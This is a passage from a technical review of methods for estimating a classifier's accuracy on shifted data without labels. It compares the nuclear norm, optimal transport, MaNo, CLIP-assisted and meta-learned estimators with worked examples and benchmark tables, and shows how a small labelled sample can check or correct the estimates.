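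*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement differently. Among neural networks, accuracy on new data is often a linear function of accuracy on old data. Where this holds, the agreement between pairs of networks tends to follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept, and fitting that line takes no labels. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old images and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 50%. The line through these points is

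new = 2 × old − 110.

A network with 85% accuracy on old data would then have an estimated 60% on new data. Developers can check beforehand whether the agreement points lie on a line, but they need several networks, and the paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

### The spread of predictions over classes

A shift can make a classifier predict a few classes again and again, sometimes with high confidence. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with dispersity, meaning how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Their preferred score is the nuclear norm. They put the softmax probabilities in a matrix $P$, with one row for each of the $N$ images and one column for each of the $K$ classes, and compute

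$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(N,K)\cdot N}}$$

where $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A matrix has several large singular values only if its rows point in different directions. Two images and two classes are enough to show the effect:

| Probabilities for image 1 | Probabilities for image 2 | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|---|
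| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Average confidence is the same in the first two rows, but the nuclear norm is lower when both images get the same class.

The nuclear norm wrongly penalizes a classifier for putting two images in the same class when both belong there. With ten classes, a classifier that is always right and fully confident scores 1 on a balanced set and 0.32 on a set containing only dogs. Milder imbalance lowers the score less. If class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next, until the rarest is a tenth the size of the most common, the score is still 0.94. Deng and colleagues tested unbalanced versions of corrupted ImageNet and found the nuclear norm less reliable when the imbalance ratio was below 0.4. Average confidence remained reliable at every ratio they tried, down to 0.1.

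### Optimal transport

Confidence optimal transport (COT), which *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes in full, assumes that the classes are about as common in the new data as in the old. It gives every new image a label so that the labels occur in the old proportions, and it picks the labels that fit the classifier's probabilities best. For equal-sized old and new sets, the estimated error is

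$$\min_{a}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - p_i(a_i)\bigr)$$

where $a_i$ is the label given to image $i$ and $p_i(a_i)$ is the classifier's probability for it. The minimum runs over all labelings with the right proportions.

Suppose cats and dogs were equally common in the old data, and the classifier gives four new pictures cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. It predicts three cats and a dog, with an average confidence of 75%. COT has to label two pictures as dogs to match the old data, so it picks the last two, which have the lowest cat probabilities. It then subtracts the probability of each assigned label from 1, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. These average 0.35, so the estimated accuracy is 65%.

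Without the constraint on proportions, every picture would get its own most probable class and the estimate would equal average confidence, so COT's estimated accuracy can never exceed average confidence. This usually helps, because classifiers tend to be overconfident after a shift. But if three of the four pictures really are cats, the constraint causes the error.

A version called COTT applies a threshold to the costs instead of averaging them, much as ATC does with confidence. The calculation can be slow because its running time grows with the cube of the number of images. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier version of the work, found batches of 2,000 images sufficient, so a large set can be processed in parts.

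### Normalised logits and gradients

MaNo, the score that Xie and colleagues propose, is also a measure of confidence. It normalises each image's logits so that they add up to 1, raises the results to the fourth power, averages them and takes the fourth root:

$$\text{MaNo} = \left(\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{ik}^{\,4}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is the normalised logit of image $i$ for class $k$. With ten classes, the score is 0.56 if every prediction is certain and 0.10 if every prediction is spread evenly.

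MaNo's normalisation is new. It uses the ordinary softmax when the classifier seems confident overall. Otherwise it replaces $e^z$ with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $1 + z + z^2/2$, which grows much more slowly and so magnifies errors in large logits less. For the earlier example's logits of 4, 1 and 0, the Taylor values are 13, 2.5 and 1, so the top class's share falls from 0.94 to 0.79. In practice, Xie and colleagues first subtract the smallest Taylor value from all three, which makes the share 0.89.

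The Taylor version can count strong evidence against a class as if it were evidence for it, because the polynomial rises again for logits below −1. A logit of −6 gives 13, the same value as a logit of 4.

On PACS with ResNet-18, the switch raised MaNo's R² from 0.541 to 0.827 and the nuclear norm's from 0.609 to 0.851. Most of MaNo's advantage on PACS therefore seems to come from the normalisation, which can also be used with other scores. It did not improve average confidence on PACS.

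Gradients are another way to measure confidence. In an earlier paper, Xie and colleagues give each image its predicted class as a provisional label if the classifier's confidence is above 0.5, and a random class otherwise. They then calculate how much one training step on these labels would change the last layer. Confident predictions cause little change, so a large gradient suggests low accuracy. The average R² was 0.970 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.837 on Office-Home, but only 0.608 on Office-31, a small set of office objects. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 on Office-31 reduced R² from 0.667 to 0.114 with ResNet-18.

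### Two benchmarks with different winners

The benchmark in which MDE averaged an R² of 0.045 on PACS also included most of these scores. The table gives their averages over three networks on natural shifts.

| Score | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.899 |
| COT | 0.857 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
| ATC | 0.486 | 0.480 | 0.507 |
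| Average confidence | 0.437 | 0.768 | 0.671 |
| Agreement | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.406 |

(For COT on Office-Home, the three networks' figures average 0.829, not the printed 0.781.)

Xie and colleagues ran this test and MaNo is their own method, so its narrow lead over COT shouldn't count for much. The gap between these two methods and MDE is far too large for that bias to explain. As with MDE, the comparison doesn't include applying a line fitted on corrupted images to natural ones. Ranking the scores by R² is also unfair to ATC, which is meant to estimate accuracy directly, without a line.

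Deng and colleagues published a benchmark the following year with nearly the opposite result for MaNo and the nuclear norm. They used corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CUB-200 (images of 200 bird species) and ImageNet. The ImageNet images have two kinds of corruption, and the second, ImageNet-3D, uses scene depth to make effects such as fog more realistic.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D | Mean |
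|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 | 0.882 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.877 |
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 | 0.874 |
| AvgEnergy | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.770 |

(The means here come from the four columns. The paper prints slightly different ones for the last three scores.)

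Weijian Deng is an author of both papers and had proposed the nuclear norm in 2023, so rivalry between separate groups can't explain the reversal. The kind of shift explains part of it, because the nuclear norm did very well on corrupted images in both benchmarks and fell behind only on natural shifts. But the kind of shift doesn't explain why MaNo's R² on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.996 in one paper and 0.892 in the other. The two papers also used different networks. ConvNeXt was again a hard case, with an R² on ImageNet-C of 0.269 for AvgEnergy and 0.391 for MaNo, but 0.967 for the nuclear norm.

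MaNo's switch may be another cause. If MaNo uses the softmax for some corrupted sets and the Taylor version for others, a single line may not fit both groups of scores. The papers also describe the switch differently. Xie and colleagues compare a threshold of 5 with the average negative log probability over all images and classes. With *K* classes, this average is at least log *K*, which is 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so MaNo would always use the softmax there. Deng and colleagues compare 5 with a divergence from uniform predictions, which can be as low as zero, so their rule allows the Taylor version on ImageNet.

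The first rule also cannot be exactly what Xie and colleagues ran. They report values of at most 5 on all their natural shifts, but DomainNet has 345 classes, for which the minimum is 5.8. Anyone adopting MaNo should check which version their code uses.

COT came second among the scores in both tables. It is probably the safest of them when the class mix is stable, but a poor choice when the mix changes.

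### Asking a second model

To help catch confident mistakes, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a second opinion from CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), works like this:

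1. Run both models on the unlabelled images. CLIP's raw similarities give almost even probabilities, so adjust its temperature until its predictions are as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. The result stands in for the missing label.
3. Score each image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and adding up the products.
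4. Choose a threshold on labelled old data, as in ATC, and count the new images above it as correct.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. If CLIP gives 0.7 and 0.3, the averaged probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 0.65. If CLIP disagrees and gives 0.3 and 0.7, the score falls to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier's prediction is presumed correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

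Across 18 groups of test sets, FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP had the lowest error on 6 of the 18 groups. Its small lead over COTT comes entirely from the four CIFAR groups, where its error averaged 5.2 points and COTT's averaged 12.0. On the other 14 groups, COTT averaged 5.2 points and FRAP 6.9. FRAP did poorly on handwritten digits, where it was off by 12.42 points and plain average confidence was off by only 1.97.

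CLIP contributes less than one might expect. When Li and colleagues replaced its predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.32 points. The best result in the paper, 5.65 points, came from SigLIP, a similar model, with a fixed temperature. Adjusting SigLIP's temperature to match the classifier, as FRAP normally does, raised the error to 7.32 points. Choosing the second model and its settings well therefore matters more than the difference between FRAP and COTT, but Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the model.

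The second model's training data also needs to cover the subject. CLIP was trained on many images of dogs and buses, but a hospital's tissue slides or a factory's X-ray images may differ as much from its training data as from the classifier's.

### Learning from other models' results

In 2026, Pham and colleagues published MetaEvaluator, which replaces the separate line for each classifier with one small network that estimates the accuracy of many models. They tested it on image classification and on Text2SQL, in which a language model turns a question into a database query.

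The network's main inputs are three distances between a model's training data and the new data, including the Fréchet distance. The network also receives a context vector, a list of numbers that describes the model. Pham and colleagues train the network on a pool of reference models with known accuracy, using 30,000 data subsets of 10,000 examples each. The examples are synthetic, with 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million edited pictures.

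To evaluate a new model, MetaEvaluator only has to learn that model's context vector. This takes a few training steps and one to two minutes in all, but it requires running the new model on labelled examples from the synthetic collection. MetaEvaluator is therefore label-free only for the user's own data.

The average error was 3.66 points on Text2SQL and 3.76 on images. The best competing methods were off by more than 9 points on both. ATC's error on images was 17.49 points, far above what Garg and colleagues found on most of their datasets, so either these shifts were harder or the competing methods were at a disadvantage. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the comparison.

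The method depends on having similar models in its reference pool. The error was 3.06 points when at least three quarters of the tested architectures also occurred in the pool, and 7.47 points when less than a quarter did. The estimate is therefore weakest for radically new designs, where an owner would most want one.

### Vision-language models and language models

The nuclear norm and COT also work when the model under test is itself a vision-language model. Deng and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on corrupted ImageNet. R² was 0.989 and 0.964 for the nuclear norm, 0.991 and 0.973 for COT, and 0.883 and 0.758 for AvgEnergy.

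They also tested how well the scores rank different models on the same unlabelled images, using 180 ordinary ImageNet models and 90 vision-language models. The average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.942 for ATC, 0.935 for the nuclear norm and 0.290 for AvgEnergy. On one ImageNet variant, AvgEnergy's correlation was negative. AvgEnergy's poor ranking across models supports the earlier suggestion that mixing classifiers contributed to MDE's poor results on PACS.

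Language models that write free text often provide neither a fixed list of classes nor a full set of logits. Pham and colleagues instead passed the text outputs through BERT and measured distances between the resulting vectors. For five models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, MetaEvaluator's average error was 4.71 points, compared with 10.87 for the best competing method and 17.92 for ATC. Newer models have since replaced these. The training data of such models aren't public, so a user would need other reference data to measure the distances from.

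Other studies measure quantities that might be used to estimate accuracy. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) studies dispersion, which is how far apart a model's internal representations of different texts are. The researchers sorted questions into groups with a known share of correct answers and measured the dispersion in each group. In one set of results for Llama models, dispersion in the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.0762 at 30% correct to 0.0893 at 100%, or about eight standard errors. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.1901 to 0.1938, or about one and a half standard errors. The trend held on all three datasets in this experiment, which were very different from those in the main one. But each comparison used groups from a single dataset, so the results don't show whether a line fitted on one dataset would give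 the right accuracy on another.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies agreement to language models, using it in place of labels to calibrate a model's confidence in its answers. In one test, the calibration data and the mathematics problems were in different languages. The method's expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. The average confidence over a test set can't differ from the accuracy by more than this error, so an accuracy estimate based on average confidence would have been off by at most 8 percentage points on average.

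A variant that also used token probabilities calibrated well when the calibration and test data were similar, but did worse than the raw probabilities when they came from different areas of mathematics. The researchers suspect that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another, a weakness that fitted lines share.

Many developers instead have a second language model grade the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines how to correct for this judge's mistakes using answers that people have graded. One correction works like Lipton and colleagues' estimate of class shares. The classes are correct and wrong answers instead of cats and dogs, and the judge's verdicts replace the classifier's predictions.

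In simulations, the true accuracy on the new answers was 50%, and accuracy on the graded ones varied from 25% to 75%. This correction remained unbiased throughout, while most of the other estimators became biased. But the simulations kept the judge's error rates the same for both sets. If the new questions are harder to grade, the correction becomes biased too.

Shifts in what people ask are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used four label-free measures to compare samples of 1,000 prompts and found significant shifts over time, between user groups and between places. Other shifts are in variables that don't appear in the text, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that these can invalidate an evaluation. For example, the correct answer to "What is the speed limit on a motorway?"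 depends on the country, much as the correct label for the ambiguous digits depended on who wrote them.

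## When is labelling a small sample the better choice?

Labelling a random sample of the new data is the better choice whenever a few hundred labels are affordable and arrive in time. On most published natural shifts, a few dozen to a few hundred labels would have matched MDE's average error. The likely error of an accuracy estimate from a labelled sample can also be calculated for any shift, unlike that of a CAME or MDE estimate.

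### What an estimation error is worth in labels

The accuracy measured on a random sample of $n$ images misses the true accuracy by about 0.8 standard errors on average. (The exact factor for a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$.) To find how many labels match a label-free method with an average error of $e$, set the two errors equal and solve for $n$:

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{0.637\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

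MDE's average error on the natural ImageNet sets was 5.48 points. If the classifier is right half the time, a random sample of 0.637 × 0.25 / 0.0548² = 53 labels would give the same average error. On CIFAR-10, MDE's error was 1.78 points, and matching it at 80% accuracy would take 0.637 × 0.16 / 0.0178², or about 320 labels.

| Method and test | Error | Labels at 50% accuracy | Labels at 80% accuracy |
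|---|---|---|---|
| MDE, Office-Home (re-test by Xie and colleagues) | 8.5 | 22 | 14 |
| MDE, MNLI | 5.76 | 48 | 31 |
| MDE, ImageNet | 5.48 | 53 | 34 |
| MDE, TinyImageNet | 2.15 | 340 | 220 |
| MDE, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 500 | 320 |
| CAME, CIFAR-10.1 (median of the 13 alternative set-ups) | 0.88 | 2,100 | 1,300 |

CAME looks far more valuable here, but its figure comes from a single test set of 2,000 images. In a set that small, labelling some of the images leaves fewer whose results must be estimated, and about 800 labels would have been enough.

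### The error bar

The table converts average errors, and someone with new data can't know which row applies to them. If they label a sample, they can calculate how uncertain their accuracy estimate is. With 53 labels and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the 95% interval extends 13.5 points each way. That is wide, but labelling four times as many images would halve it.

The calculation needs only a random sample and correct labels. It works just as well if the new data contain unknown classes, confident mistakes or adversarial images, because a person marks those predictions wrong. In the earlier example of the ambiguous 1s and 7s, no label-free method could tell 90% accuracy from 50%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen digits would separate the two cases, because the classifier would get about 90 right in one and about 50 in the other. But if the labellers get 3% of the images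 wrong, the estimate can be off by up to 3 more percentage points, which the error bar doesn't include.

Reliability for every class takes many more labels. Han and colleagues show that labels from the new data restore the guarantee for prediction sets under any shift, provided there are enough for each class. Suppose the sets must contain the true label at least 90% of the time for each of ten classes, with 95% confidence that this holds for all of them. Their procedure then needs at least 57 labelled examples per class. With fewer, it has to include that class in every set. For 1,000 classes the minimum is 101 each, or 101,000 labels. Rare classes increase the number of images to label, since a class that makes up 1% of the images turns up only about 57 times in 5,700 random draws.

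### When labels are out of reach

Some labels are expensive. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) includes an application in which models predict how mutations affect a protein, and each true value comes from a slow laboratory experiment. Other labels arrive too late. A hospital that wants to know this month whether its survival model still works can't wait years for the outcomes. Privacy rules may also prevent anyone from looking at images to label them.

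Labelling small samples also becomes less practical as the number of test sets grows. A company with 1,000 cameras that labels 100 pictures from each every week needs 100,000 labels a week, which takes about 278 hours at ten seconds per picture. It could instead compute a label-free score for every camera and label pictures only from the ten with the worst scores, which takes 1,000 labels.

Ranking sites by accuracy also takes many labels if labels are all you use. If a classifier is right 80% of the time at one site and 82% at another, it takes about 3,000 labels from each site to distinguish the two-point gap from sampling error. A label-free score can rank the sites with very little work. But MDE's ranking was nearly useless on PACS, so it's also worth labelling samples from a few sites that the score ranks highly.

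### What each method requires

| | CAME | MDE | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes, with the contrastive task | None | None |
| Access to the model | Logits or predictions, plus the projection head's output | Logits | Predicted classes |
| Labelled sample sets | 400 | 95 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 75 for TinyImageNet | None |
| New images | At least one full batch of the size used in fitting (128 or 2,048) | As many as in each sample set, unless the score is corrected for size | As many as there are labels |
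| Passes through the network per new image | Two, one for each altered copy | One | One |
| Labels from the new data | None | None | All of the sample |

Retraining is the most time-consuming part of CAME. Peng and colleagues trained for 700 epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and 300 on the CIFAR datasets. For the COCO objects and TinyImageNet, they started from pretrained networks and needed only 50. They rank CAME's running time second-lowest among five groups of methods, after confidence-based methods, but the ranking includes no timings and presumably leaves out the retraining.

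Peng and colleagues give a similar rough ranking for MDE, in which it is slower than average confidence and ATC, level with the nuclear norm, and faster than the Fréchet distance. Most of its computing time goes to running the classifier on the sample sets. In a test by Boyeau and colleagues, a ResNet-101 took 237 seconds to classify 50,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card. At that speed, classifying 95 corrupted copies of the set would take a little over six hours, though this is needed only once per classifier.

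### Correcting many machine guesses with a few labels

Someone with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled images doesn't have to choose between them. Boyeau and colleagues combine the two using prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general statistical method for correcting machine predictions with a small number of true values. They too call their approach AutoEval, but unlike CAME and MDE it always needs some labels from the new data. Their estimate of accuracy is

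$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{u} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] - \lambda\, p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i^{u}$ is the classifier's highest probability for unlabelled image $i$, $p_i$ is the same for labelled image $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ and $y_i$ are that image's predicted and true classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far to rely on the confidences.

Suppose first that $\lambda = 1$ and that the classifier's average confidence is 85% on the 10,000 unlabelled images and 83% on the 100 labelled ones, of which it gets 72 right. The classifier is overconfident by 83 − 72 = 11 points on the labelled images, so the estimate is 85 − 11 = 74%. This is higher than the 72% accuracy on the labelled images because those images looked slightly harder than the rest.

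The estimate is unbiased because both groups of images come from the same source, so their average confidences are equal in expectation and cancel for any $\lambda$. This leaves the expected share of correct predictions. The estimate stays unbiased however badly calibrated the classifier is, although poor confidences make it noisier.

How many labels this saves depends on how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance for the best possible $\lambda$. When there are far more unlabelled than labelled images, $n$ labels become as good as

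$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels used alone, where $r$ is the correlation between the machine's guess and the truth. With $r = 0.58$, 100 labels do the work of 150.

Boyeau and colleagues found roughly this. The effective number of labels rose by about 50% for five ImageNet classifiers and by a similar amount for the protein models. It rose by 20% to 25% for comparisons between chatbots, with a language model as the judge. But the ImageNet test involved no shift. After a shift that causes many confident mistakes, $r$ would be lower and the method would save fewer labels.

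A second model can supply the guesses instead. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the second model marks answers right or wrong and is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half the labels. In their experiments on language models, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Energies could also serve as the machine guesses, with a negative $\lambda$ because a low energy is supposed to go with a correct prediction. MDE's second softmax would add nothing here, because it flips the sign of each energy and adds the same constant for every image, which cancels in the formula. Boyeau and colleagues used only softmax probabilities for their image classifiers, so it is unknown how many labels energies would save.

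### Two ways the correction goes wrong

The first is labelling images that don't represent the full set. In one experiment, Boyeau and colleagues chose images for labelling more often when a network predicted they belonged to one class. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 90% of the time did so only 50% of the time with 50 labels, and 16% with 500. More labels made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Weighting the labelled images to correct for the uneven selection raised the figure to between 91% and 94%.

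So a developer shouldn't label only the images that are easiest to obtain or that look suspicious. Uneven selection can be useful if it is deliberate. *Active testing*, which *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) describes briefly, picks the most informative examples to label while keeping the estimate unbiased. This generally means recording each image's chance of selection and weighting the results to correct for the uneven selection.

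The second problem is choosing $\lambda$. Boyeau and colleagues set it from the labelled data and report that even a very poor source of guesses does no harm. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only with many labels. With few, the error in estimating $\lambda$ can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data with $n$ labels, the correlation has to exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the guesses to help, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Using the same labels to set $\lambda$ and to estimate accuracy also slightly biases the estimate and makes the intervals too narrow.

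Their remedy is to split the labels in half, set $\lambda$ on one half, estimate accuracy on the other, then swap the halves and average. This removes the bias but raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 100. The correlation for a classifier's confidence will often exceed 0.14, so the combination is usually worth trying with 100 labels. With 20, the plain share of correct predictions is safer unless there is good reason to trust the confidences.

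### A check with 100 labels

A small labelled sample can also test whether a fitted line still holds. If the line gives an estimated accuracy of 80% for a new set, you can draw 100 images from that set at random, label them without looking at the classifier's predictions, and count how many the classifier got right.

If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error with 100 labelled examples is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points, so the measured accuracy should fall within 1.96 × 4 ≈ 7.8 points of 80% about 95% of the time.

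| Correct out of 100 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 88 or more | The line's estimate is too low. Use the labels instead. |
| 73 to 87 | The labels don't contradict the line. Keep it for this set. |
| 72 or fewer | The line's estimate is too high. Use the labels instead. |

A count of 64 is four standard errors below the estimate, so the line no longer holds. The best estimate is then 64%, plus or minus 9 points, and more labels would narrow that margin.

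A count of 74 is harder to interpret. It is within the range, but its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 83%, so the line's estimate could still be 15 points too high. The check is much better at detecting large errors than small ones. It detects the line's error about 94% of the time if the true accuracy is 65%, about 70% of the time if it is 70%, and only 28% of the time if it is 75%. Ruling out a 5-point error takes several hundred labels, and with that many the line adds little.

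Deng and Zheng's straight-line fit gave estimates about 14 points too low for both Caltech and USPS. A check with 100 labels would have exposed the error about 99% of the time for Caltech and 83% of the time for USPS. CAME's estimate for the corrupted TinyImageNet pictures was about 2 points too high, and 100 labels would almost never have exposed an error that small.

Even a good line has some scatter, and a developer who knows its size can allow for it. If the line was typically off by 3 points on sample sets not used to fit it, the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and only a count of 70 or fewer, or 90 or more, justifies dropping the line.

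A pass applies only to the set that the 100 images came from, so a new camera or a new hospital needs a new sample. With the limits in the table, a line that is exactly right fails about 6% of checks, so weekly checks produce about three false alarms a year. After a single narrow failure, it makes sense to label another 100 images before abandoning the line.
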